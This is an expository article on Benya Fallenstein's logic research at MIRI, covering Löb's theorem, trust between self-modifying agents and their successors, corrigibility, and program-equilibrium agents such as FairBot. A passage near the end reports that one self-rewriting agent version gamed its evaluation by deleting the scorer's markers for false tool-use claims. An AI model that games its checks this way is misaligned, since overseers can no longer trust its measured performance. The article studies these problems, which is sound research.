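# Benya Fallenstein's work on self-reference, reflective oracles and corrigibility

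## Benya Fallenstein and the logic behind her work

Benya Fallenstein is a mathematician who worked in the mid-2010s at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that then focused mainly on how to build smarter-than-human AI without causing a catastrophe. Her papers examine what happens when agents, meaning programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, have to reason about other reasoners. An agent may have to judge a successor it is about to build, play a game against a program that is predicting it, or deal with people who can switch it off. The agent must then reason about its own reasoning, and logicians have known since the 1930s that self-reference of this kind causes problems.

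### Career and papers

Fallenstein earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics at the University of Vienna. In the summer of 2013, she was modelling human and animal behaviour at Bristol University and thinking about logic and AI in her spare time, according to the interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (MIRI, 2013). She had already attended two MIRI research workshops. After another workshop that December, she wrote *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013), which presents a result she and the researcher Paul Christiano had found. MIRI (2014) announced her as a new team member on 13 March 2014.

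She later led a MIRI project for which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, recommended a grant of $250,000. The project's aims included better toy models of agents that do not resist correction. Kumar (2016) reported in *AI Researcher Benja Fallenstein* that the project's largest result came from research led by her colleague Scott Garrabrant. That result was "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

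The spelling of her first name varies. The computer science bibliography dblp lists her as "Benja" on her 2015 papers and "Benya" on her 2016 papers. MIRI's biography of her uses "Benya" and "she".

Nearly everything Fallenstein published was joint work, so credit for a result goes to all its authors unless there is a record of who did what. One exception is a 2015 paper on theorem provers. A reviewer noted that the logical idea it applies was Fallenstein's, and MIRI explained that the paper had come up for review mainly because of Ramana Kumar's contributions to the theorem-proving side. Other papers are closer to game theory. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read one another's source code before they play. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) starts from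 the objection that the standard mathematical ideals of learning do not allow for a second learner of equal power in the world.

| Year | Paper | Co-authors | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* | Barasz, Christiano, Herreshoff, LaVictoire, Yudkowsky | Can programs that read each other's code cooperate without risk of exploitation? |
| 2014 | *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* | Soares | What goes wrong when an agent treats its future self as part of its environment? |
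| 2015 | *Vingean Reflection* | Soares | How can an agent reason reliably about successors smarter than itself? |
| 2015 | *Corrigibility* | Soares, Yudkowsky, Armstrong | Which preferences make an agent accept shutdown without seeking or avoiding it? |
| 2015 | *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* | Soares | What would follow if a program did something that it in fact never does? |
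| 2015 | *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | Ramana Kumar | How far can a theorem prover rely on proofs about its own logic? |
| 2015 | *Reflective Oracles* | Taylor, Christiano | Can agents that model each other as ordinary parts of the world provide a basis for game theory? |
| 2015 | *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* | Soares, Taylor | Can an ideal learner predict a world that contains its equals? |
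| 2016 | *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* | Leike, Taylor | Can agents learn to play well against unknown agents as capable as themselves? |

### Why study agents that nobody can build

Many of the agents in these papers could never run on a real computer. Some search through infinitely many possible proofs before they act. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) made the case for studying them anyway in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda whose first version MIRI released on 23 December 2014. They argued that tests alone cannot justify confidence in a system smarter than its designers, because it may find strategies the designers never imagined. One also has to understand what problem the system is supposed to solve, and why this particular system solves it. Theorists could start on the first question at once, but the second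 must wait until such systems exist. Soares and Fallenstein used chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that works through the whole tree of moves and replies. No computer can build the full tree, but it would be hard to justify confidence in a practical chess program without the idea of it.

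The analogy is weak in one respect, because no one has defined acting well in the world as exactly as winning at chess was defined long before Shannon wrote. Soares and Fallenstein would answer that they were looking for that missing definition. They also conceded that practice has often come before theory, and claimed only that theory should come first where mistakes can kill people. MIRI parted ways with its Agent Foundations team at the end of June 2024, after Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had grown pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. MIRI now focuses on communications and governance, with a small amount of in-house technical alignment research (MIRI 2025).

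An ideal rational agent is usually defined as one that maximises expected utility. It assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each action, it multiplies each outcome's utility by the outcome's probability given that action, and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the largest total. Much of Fallenstein's work uses a stricter rule, under which the agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action leads to a good outcome.

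She did not expect real AI systems to work that way. In the 2013 interview she called the rule a toy model and gave two reasons for studying it. First, its obstacles come from self-reference rather than from proof as such. Self-reference also underlies Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will run forever, as well as limits on simple-minded kinds of probabilistic reasoning. Her second reason was reliability. If an AI rewrites itself a billion times, its goals will survive the whole series with at least 99% probability as long as each rewrite has less than a one in 100 billion chance of going wrong. Formal proof was the only method she knew of that gives that much confidence.

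Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, had said he would first try a martingale, a statistical process arranged so that its failures tend to come together, which keeps the total risk bounded over very long stretches. Fallenstein granted that this would let an agent take somewhat larger risks at some steps. But she replied that most steps would still need extreme confidence, which experiments could not supply because nobody can simulate in advance how a superintelligent successor will behave. Her reply depends on the AI improving by discrete rewrites and checking each one before making it. If machines improve in some other way, the argument depends on the first reason, which has some support from her 2014 working paper on probabilistic logic. Soares and Fallenstein cited that paper as evidence that many of the obstacles remain when probabilities replace proofs.

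### Formal theories and provability

A formal theory is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard example. Its axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication, and they include the principle of induction. The set theory ZFC is much stronger, and mathematicians can carry out nearly all of ordinary mathematics in it. A proof is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier statements by one of the rules. A simple program can check a proof.

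If the theory T contains a proof of the statement φ, logicians write T ⊢ φ and read it as "T proves φ". A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory may still prove false statements.

PA is a theory about numbers, but it can also express statements about proofs. Kurt Gödel gave every statement and every list of statements a code number. The relation "list m is a proof of statement n" then becomes a relation between two numbers, which a mechanical calculation can decide, and PA has a formula for it. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* shows that putting "there is an m such that" in front of this formula gives one that is true of exactly the code numbers of provable statements, provided that the theory is sound. Applied to φ, the new formula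 is written □φ. It means "φ has a proof in T", and it is itself a statement inside T.

T ⊢ φ is a mathematician's statement about the theory T, made from outside it, while □φ is a sentence of the theory, which T may or may not prove. If T contains a proof of φ, then T also proves □φ, because it can check the finite proof line by line. But if T contains no proof of φ, T may be unable to prove that none exists, since that is a claim about infinitely many candidate proofs.

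### Sentences and programs that refer to themselves

A program that reasons about itself needs some way to get hold of its own source code, and it may seem that no text could contain a complete copy of itself. The trick is to include a recipe for the copy. Consider this instruction:

*Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:* "Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

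Anybody who obeys the instruction writes out all of it, including the quotation. Programmers call a program that prints its own source code a quine. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem generalises the trick. For any computation that takes source code as input, there is a program that performs that computation on its own source code. A program can therefore check whether an opponent's code is identical to its own, or search for proofs about what the opponent will do against it.

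The counterpart for sentences is the diagonal lemma. For any property P of code numbers that the theory T can express, there is a sentence ψ for which T proves that ψ holds exactly when P is true of ψ's own code number. The construction uses the formula D(x), defined as "P is true of the code number of the sentence that results from putting the number x into the formula with code x". D has its own code number, d. Putting d into D gives the sentence D(d), which means that P is true of the code number of the sentence that results from putting d into the formula with code d. That formula is D, so the resulting sentence is D(d) itself, and D(d) is the required ψ. Barasz and colleagues use "quining" loosely for both techniques, and they need both because they treat their agents sometimes as programs and sometimes as formulas of arithmetic.

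### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if a theory T is consistent, includes PA, and has axioms that a program can list, then T does not prove its own consistency, expressed as ¬□(0 = 1).

Adding the axiom "PA is consistent" to PA gives a theory that Barasz and colleagues call PA+1. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent but cannot prove its own consistency. PA+2 proves that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. One can also add the opposite axiom, that PA is inconsistent. By the theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency, so this axiom creates no contradiction. The axiom is still false, so the resulting theory is a standard example of one that is consistent but unsound.

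Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, goes further. It deals with statements of the form □φ → φ, "if φ is provable, then φ". Each expresses trust in the theory's proofs of one sentence φ, and anyone who believes that PA is sound will accept all of them. The theorem is that if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ. T therefore proves that its proofs of φ are trustworthy only if it already proves φ.

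The proof needs three facts about □. They hold for PA and for the usual theories that extend it:

- (a) If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- (b) T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Anyone with proofs of A → B and of A can join them into a proof of B.
- (c) T proves □A → □□A. This is fact (a) carried out inside the theory.

Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ, "if ψ is provable, then φ". T then proves each of these lines:

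1. ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is half of the equivalence.
2. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 1 by (a) and (b).
3. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 2 by (b).
4. □ψ → □φ, from line 3, because (c) supplies □□ψ.
5. □ψ → φ, from line 4 and the supposition □φ → φ.
6. ψ, because line 5 is equivalent to ψ.
7. □ψ, from line 6 by (a).
8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

The sentence ψ is related to an old paradox, "if this sentence is true, then φ". With "true" in place of "provable", the same reasoning would establish any φ without a supposition. This is one way to see why a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences, as Alfred Tarski showed. With "provable", the argument reaches line 4 without a supposition, but the steps after that require the trust that the theorem supposes.

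Gödel's result follows from Löb's theorem when φ is 0 = 1. The supposition becomes □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. Since T proves that 0 = 1 is false, this is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1), the statement that T is consistent. So if T proves its own consistency, then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1, which makes it inconsistent.

The general version is a bigger problem for an agent that relies on proofs. A theory that proved □φ → φ for every φ would prove every φ, including false ones, so no consistent theory of this kind can prove that all its own proofs are sound. A stronger theory can prove this about a weaker one, as ZFC does for PA, but a theory can't do so for itself or for a stronger theory. Löb's theorem can help two programs cooperate when each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate. But it is a barrier for an agent that wants to hand its work to a successor with the same theory, and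 MIRI's researchers named this barrier the Löbian obstacle.

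## How an agent can trust a smarter successor

The Löbian obstacle matters because an AI system might build a system more intelligent than itself, or rewrite itself to become more intelligent. The reliability of the final system would then depend on how well the first one reasoned about its successors. But the first system cannot work out in advance what a smarter successor will do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle in 2013, after Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for humans to predict agents smarter than themselves. In their research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein compared a military drone with an AI general. Existing verification techniques could ensure that the drone obeys its rules of engagement. A general running a whole war will think of plans that nobody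 listed beforehand, so any case for trusting it has to be more abstract.

Fallenstein and Soares called reliable reasoning about smarter successors "Vingean reflection", and made the term the title of a 2015 paper. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report*, they argued that formal models should respect the Vingean principle and that expected utility maximisation fails to do so. If an agent can build a successor, the outcomes depend on what the successor does, so an ideal maximiser computes the successor's choices. An agent that uses proofs might instead prove that its successor will never do worse than some safe default, without knowing what the successor will do.

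Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already studied agents of this kind in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A tiling agent approves successors that resemble it and share its goals. Those successors approve similar ones in turn, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

### The suggester and the verifier

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) presents a model small enough to show exactly where such approval fails. The model uses Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's idea that an agent is part of its environment. A future version of the agent is then one more object in the world, and the agent has to convince itself that this object will behave well. The agent makes a single observation o and chooses a single action a. The action determines both the agent's outward behavior and the program it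 runs afterwards, so rewriting its own code is an action like any other. The expected utility of a after observing o is EU(o, a), a number between 0 and 1. The agent only needs a definition of EU that it can use in proofs, and never has to calculate the number itself.

The agent has a fallback policy, which gives a default action for every observation and can be as modest as "do nothing". It also has a suggester, a clever program that nobody fully trusts. The suggester proposes an action a, along with a proof in some formal theory T of the statement

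EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)).

This statement is the target theorem. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes action a if the proof is valid and the fallback action otherwise. Anyone who believes T is sound can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, however unreliable the suggester is.

Now suppose that a would turn the agent into a successor with the same architecture, but with its own suggester, its own fallback policy (fallback′) and its own theory T′. To approve the rewrite, the agent needs a proof in T of the target theorem for a. Fallenstein and Soares derived it from three statements:

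1. EU(o, a) is the probability-weighted average of EU′(o′, successor(o′)) over the observations o′ that the successor might make.
2. The same average, with fallback′(o′) in place of successor(o′), is at least EU(o, fallback(o)).
3. For every o′, EU′(o′, successor(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, fallback′(o′)).

The full average has an extra term for the chance that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, so that the successor's program no longer determines what happens. Statements 1 and 2 amount to assumptions about the world, namely that a carries out the rewrite and that the new fallback policy is no worse than the old one. Given these, statement 3 is enough, because switching from the new fallback to the successor's actual choices can only raise the average.

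Statement 3 seems easy to prove. From the successor's source code, T can establish that the successor always takes either its fallback action, which makes the two sides equal, or an action for which T′ proves the inequality. To get from "T′ proves the inequality" to the inequality itself, T needs an axiom for every formula φ(n): for all n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n). The axiom includes the variable n because, under the Vingean principle, the agent does not know which action its successor will choose, only that the successor will have a proof for it.

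### Too much trust and too little

If the successor keeps the same theory, so that T′ = T, the theory needs such an axiom about itself. One can write down a theory like this, but by Löb's theorem it proves every φ(n) to which the axiom applies. It proves, for example, that every action is at least as good as the successor's fallback action, and because it is inconsistent, it also proves the opposite. The verifier was the only protection against a bad suggester, and with this theory it will accept a proof for any action.

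Fallenstein and Soares gave an example that needs no formal logic. An agent wants a certain button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves it with the same code in the same situation one step later. The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed even if it waits again. It trusts its arguments to be sound, so it concludes that the button will get pressed either way and that waiting now does no harm. It therefore waits. The same reasoning applies at every later step, with each version of the agent relying on a later one to press the button, so the button never gets pressed. This is the procrastination paradox.

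In the formal version, pressing has utility 1 and is the fallback action, while waiting has the same utility as the agent's next choice. With T′ = T and the axiom of self-trust, the derivation above yields a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing. But the informal argument needs only enough trust in the successor's reasoning, so the problem may not be specific to proofs. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others designed a logic that uses probabilities in place of proofs, partly to get around the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein's 2014 working paper on probabilistic logic showed that the paradox arises in that logic in almost the same form.

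An agent that uses plain ZFC has no axiom of self-trust, so it can't prove that waiting is acceptable and falls back on pressing the button. As Fallenstein and Soares remarked, the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. A serious drawback is that ZFC also blocks harmless rewrites that rest on the same argument. The agent could not even justify replacing its suggester with a faster one and leaving everything else alone. A solution would have to allow the faster suggester without also allowing endless delay.

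### Towers and endless sequences

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had discussed a simple way for an agent to approve some rewrites of itself. Let T0 be ZFC, let T1 be T0 plus axioms stating that whatever T0 proves is true, let T2 add the same axioms about T1, and so on. These theories are all consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite number so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, which can approve one that uses T5. After seven rewrites the agent uses T0, and the argument cannot justify an eighth.

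An anonymous reviewer of MIRI's later work suggested starting from a much larger number than seven, as an easier solution than those MIRI usually pursued. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, replied that a refusal to pick a big number was not what kept anyone from running such agents. The researchers wanted to know why their best models of abstract reasoning could not handle self-reference, and a longer tower doesn't explain that. The reviewer also proposed letting an agent improve one component at a time, provided that each component kept certain weak properties. Soares said MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it did not help, but he gave no details.

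Fallenstein's infinite sequence of theories from 2013 removes the limit. Every theory in the sequence is sound, and each proves that the next is right about a certain class of statements. An agent that uses T0 can therefore approve a successor that uses T1, which can approve one that uses T2, and so on forever. No theory has to prove its own soundness, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this.

The class of statements has a definite form: "for every time t, ψ(t)", where a computer can settle ψ(t) for any given t. An example is "at every time t, the AI has not destroyed the world up to t". A comparison of expected utilities does not look like this, but Fallenstein and Soares found a way to rewrite it. Suppose that utility arrives in instalments between 0 and 1, and that the instalment at time t has a weight γ(t), with the weights adding up to a finite total. Let u(t) be the expected instalments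 from the proposed action and v(t) those from the fallback. The proposed action is at least as good as the fallback exactly when, for all cut-off times M and N,

[γ(0)u(0) + … + γ(M)u(M)] + [γ(M+1) + γ(M+2) + …] ≥ γ(0)v(0) + … + γ(N)v(N).

The second bracket is the most the proposed action could still earn after time M. If the instalments, the weights and their total are all computable fractions, a computer can check the inequality for any given M and N. The whole comparison then has the required form, and the agent can rely on its successor's proofs of it.

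"The button is eventually pressed" does not have this form, because no amount of waiting could show that it is false. An agent that uses one of Fallenstein's theories therefore cannot accept the statement just because its successor has proved it, which blocks the argument for waiting. But the same restriction stops the agent from delegating a task without a deadline, even to a successor that would do it. A statement with a deadline, such as "The button is pressed by noon tomorrow", causes no difficulty. Neither does a utility that shrinks with every step of delay, since waiting is then worse than pressing.

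All this still depends on what the agent can prove about its surroundings. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) used a similar proof to show that such agents can tile in causal graphs with a specific structure, and simplified the conditions they need.

### The Gödel machine

The best-known design for a self-improving agent that relies on proofs is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) describes a machine that starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and axioms about its hardware, its environment and its own initial code. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that an immediate rewrite has higher utility than leaving the code as it is, which includes the option of finding a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber concluded that any rewrite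 the machine makes is the best available, given its resources and its initial method of searching for proofs.

In terms of the 2014 model, a Gödel machine is a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to become another suggester-verifier agent. Fallenstein and Soares found two difficulties with this. First, the machine faces the ordinary Löbian obstacle, because it cannot prove that a successor with the same theory is consistent. Second, it cannot prove that any other action is strictly better than its fallback. The machine cannot rule out that its theory is inconsistent, in which case the verifier would accept any policy for which the suggester happened to produce a proof. That policy could by luck be the optimal one, so the fallback might, for all the machine can prove, lead to the best possible result.

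Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove, but he thought this was no cause for worry because humans could not do much without a proof either. The Löbian obstacle is a difficult case for this reply, because humans can argue for the rewrite on the grounds that the theory is sound and a successor that uses it will therefore choose well. The machine can't make this argument inside its own theory. It may still find a different proof about a particular successor, so the obstacle does not show that a Gödel machine would never rewrite itself. But by the Vingean principle, the machine can't construct such a proof by tracing what the successor will do if the successor is much smarter.

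### Reflection in a theorem prover

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented some of these ideas in software in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). HOL is a family of programs for constructing and checking proofs in higher-order logic, which allows general statements about functions and sets as well as individual objects. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". They avoided the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem by assuming a large cardinal, which let them build a model of HOL's logic inside HOL and argue that whatever the logic proves is true in that model.

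With an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals, they could extend the principle to what Fallenstein called model polymorphism. Creighton (2019) explained in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* that an agent using this approach proves an action is safe for some number of further steps, without specifying the number. A successor can then use the same proof with a smaller number.

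Kumar's team then tried the method on a toy agent in Botworld, a simulated environment. Kumar told Creighton that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection had been a massive effort. The team built much of the infrastructure and learned what a prototype agent would require. Soares had reported in 2016 that progress was slow because HOL needed more development.

### Outside reviews and the objection from realism

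The HOL paper was among five recent results that Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on risks from AI, examined in 2016 before deciding on a grant to MIRI. Fallenstein co-authored two of them. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and the outside academics it commissioned found the work as a whole nontrivial but unimpressive, and the advisers likened the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The HOL paper was a "notable exception", and its external reviewer thought that relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. But the same reviewer noted that the paper included no test of the method on a self-modifying program, and that it seemed to lack an executable checker for proofs represented inside HOL, which such a program would need.

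Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years but recommended $500,000, mainly because of doubts about the research's relevance. The advisers agreed strongly that MIRI's research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came within 20 years through deep learning, the route AI has since taken. The review did not cover the 2014 model, because Open Philanthropy had asked for recent work and favoured newer staff. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years.

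One internal reviewer doubted the work's relevance, arguing that real agents will be heuristic reasoners that use logic where it helps, so problems about proving theorems may never affect them. Another agreed with Christiano's sceptical essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* and thought a probabilistic reasoner could judge its own reliability on the kinds of evidence humans use.

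Fallenstein and Soares had answered this objection in the 2014 paper with the two reasons from Fallenstein's 2013 interview, the need for reliability and the wider reach of self-reference. They added that formal logic, though a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, suits source code, which is itself a formal object. The post *Trustworthy automated philosophy?* describes a similar division of work, in which an AI building a database system could use rough judgement to choose the algorithms and high-confidence reasoning to make sure the result works.

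Soares added that if heuristics approximate a method that would fail, the heuristics will probably fail too. This argument is somewhat persuasive, but a heuristic doesn't have to approximate an agent that demands proof of its own soundness. Soares also agreed that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the problem. He and the advisers still disagreed about whether anyone could make smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled account of how it reasons, and Soares was much more pessimistic.

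### Probabilities, approximations and tests

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, supplied some of the probabilistic reasoning that Soares had in mind. It treats the probability of a mathematical statement as a price in a market. Roughly, the prices must be such that no efficient trading strategy can earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a reasoner comes to trust its future self. On the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability above 70%, it gives the statement at least about 70% now. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because the trust is approximate and holds only in the long run.

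Kumar suggested to Creighton that logical inductors might solve the problem of self-reference. They make it easier to accept that a reasoner can trust itself without contradiction. But the theorem concerns beliefs, while a successor also acts, and it gives no guarantee for any particular day. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers had complained that an earlier MIRI paper on the same subject studied behavior in the limit, when it should have asked whether a fixed system behaves reasonably.

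More recent work on tiling also allows for error. The working note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* builds on a result that it cites as DHR25. That result assumes, among other things, that the agent makes no error about which future action will be best, which is a strong assumption under the Vingean principle. The note shows that an error of size ε in this judgment adds to the error in the final result but does not grow. Tiling still requires the error to shrink to zero as the agent learns, across all the ways the agent could change itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that no system can fully certify its successor and aims instead for approximate trust over a limited period.

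Other researchers have replaced proof with testing. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, cites the original tiling paper alongside the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the code of a programming agent and an archive keeps the working versions for further rewriting. Its developers reported that the agent's score on a benchmark of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. The agent never has to prove that a rewrite is an improvement, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise. But a test only measures how a successor performs on that test. In one experiment, the developers rewarded versions that stopped making false claims about having used software tools. One version scored highly by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect such claims.

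*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes a more general form of this failure. An agent's true performance can fall while its measured performance does not, even if no rewrite changes its goals. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes bringing proofs back, now that language models and verification tools have improved. A program could modify itself only if each change came with a proof that the change preserved the required properties. This is close to the 2014 model, with a language model as the suggester. If a change replaced the proof checker with one for an equally strong theory, the system would still need a reason to trust the new checker's proofs, and Löb's theorem would apply again.

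## How agents can predict one another

An agent may have to predict other agents while they are predicting it. If two agents each try to do this by running the other's source code, each simulation contains another simulation, and neither program ever finishes.

Unlimited computing power would not remove the difficulty. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly. If the first player chooses heads, the second foresees this and chooses tails. But the first player foresees that too and chooses tails, contradicting the assumption that it chose heads. Starting from tails leads to the same kind of contradiction. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that even a halting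 oracle, an imaginary device that knows whether any ordinary program will finish, would not help. A program with a halting oracle could predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other programs that use the oracle.

Fallenstein and her co-authors explored two ways for one agent to predict another. The agent can look for a proof of what the other will do, or it can consult an oracle that sometimes answers at random.

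### Cooperation by proof

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect if they play only once. Barasz and colleagues studied a version in which the players are programs and each receives the other's source code before choosing.

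The simplest program that can safely cooperate in this version is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. A player facing CliqueBot can do no better than to submit CliqueBot too. Two CliqueBots are therefore an example of what the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz named a "program equilibrium" in 2004, a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one. But CliqueBot is fragile, because it defects against a copy of itself with one extra comment in the code and against the same program written in another programming language.

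FairBot is more flexible. It searches for a proof in Peano Arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as PA is sound, no program can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved in an unpublished draft. This is harder to see, because each is looking for a proof that the other will cooperate, and it might seem that both searches would fail. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reported asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen in a version of this case, and none at first gave the right answer for a valid reason. To prove the result, let φ be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If φ is provable, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate,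 which makes φ true. PA can establish this from FairBot's source code, so PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

The argument also works for two FairBots with different code. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. PA proves □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" gives proofs of both A and B, so PA proves that if "A and B" is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves "A and B", so the two FairBots cooperate.

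### PrudentBot and the search for an optimal program

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and get 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues considered this a flaw, and they warned against thinking of such opponents as people. Their example was someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate into something much worse but almost certainly won't, so one could describe it as a CooperateBot. Cooperating in return would mean spreading the virus to friends, which nobody would do for that reason.

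They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with an opponent X only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

The second condition needs the stronger theory PA+1. Suppose X is FairBot, which defects against DefectBot because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. PA cannot rule out such a proof, but PA+1 can, because it assumes that PA is consistent. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it could never confirm that FairBot or another PrudentBot would defect against DefectBot, so it would defect against both.

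| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

All four programs are modal agents. A modal agent's choice depends only on what a formal theory can prove about how its opponent treats it and certain simpler modal agents. An algorithm can work out what any two modal agents will do against each other, and two of the paper's authors wrote a program that checked their results this way. PrudentBot's test involving DefectBot is necessary. If a modal agent considers only how its opponent treats it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then the agent also cooperates with CooperateBot, because in both cases PA proves that the opponent cooperates and the agent has no other information.

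No program can do best against every opponent, because somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker sense in which PrudentBot might be optimal among modal agents, but found no satisfying one. If two modal agents behave differently against some modal opponent, there is a modal agent that rewards one and punishes the other. TrollBot, for instance, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. They did not expect anyone to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they had no formal definition that would exclude it. They also denied that their results show intelligent agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, because the programs need a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and perhaps an impractical amount of computation.

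### Programs with limited resources

FairBot as defined above may have to search through infinitely many proofs. Critch studied FairBot_k, a version that checks only proofs of up to k characters. The ordinary form of Löb's theorem doesn't apply to FairBot_k, because the proof it guarantees might be longer than k characters. Critch therefore proved a bounded form of the theorem that keeps track of proof length.

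The theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k. Suppose a theory proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f(k) grows fast enough, the theory also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold, though the theorem doesn't give the threshold's value. In a proof system designed for easy checking, f(k) only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k. When p(k) is "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k" and f(k) is k, the supposition holds because of how FairBot_k works, so two copies cooperate once k is large enough. Critch extended this result to pairs of different programs, provided that each searches through longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer.

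Simulation can also work if the programs sometimes skip it. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates without simulating with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually stops. *Math for AI safety*, a 2026 survey for mathematicians, reports that supporters of this approach consider it more robust than Löbian cooperation and easier to understand. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that these programs can recurse forever if each has to run more than one simulation. They are therefore poorly suited to games with more than two players.

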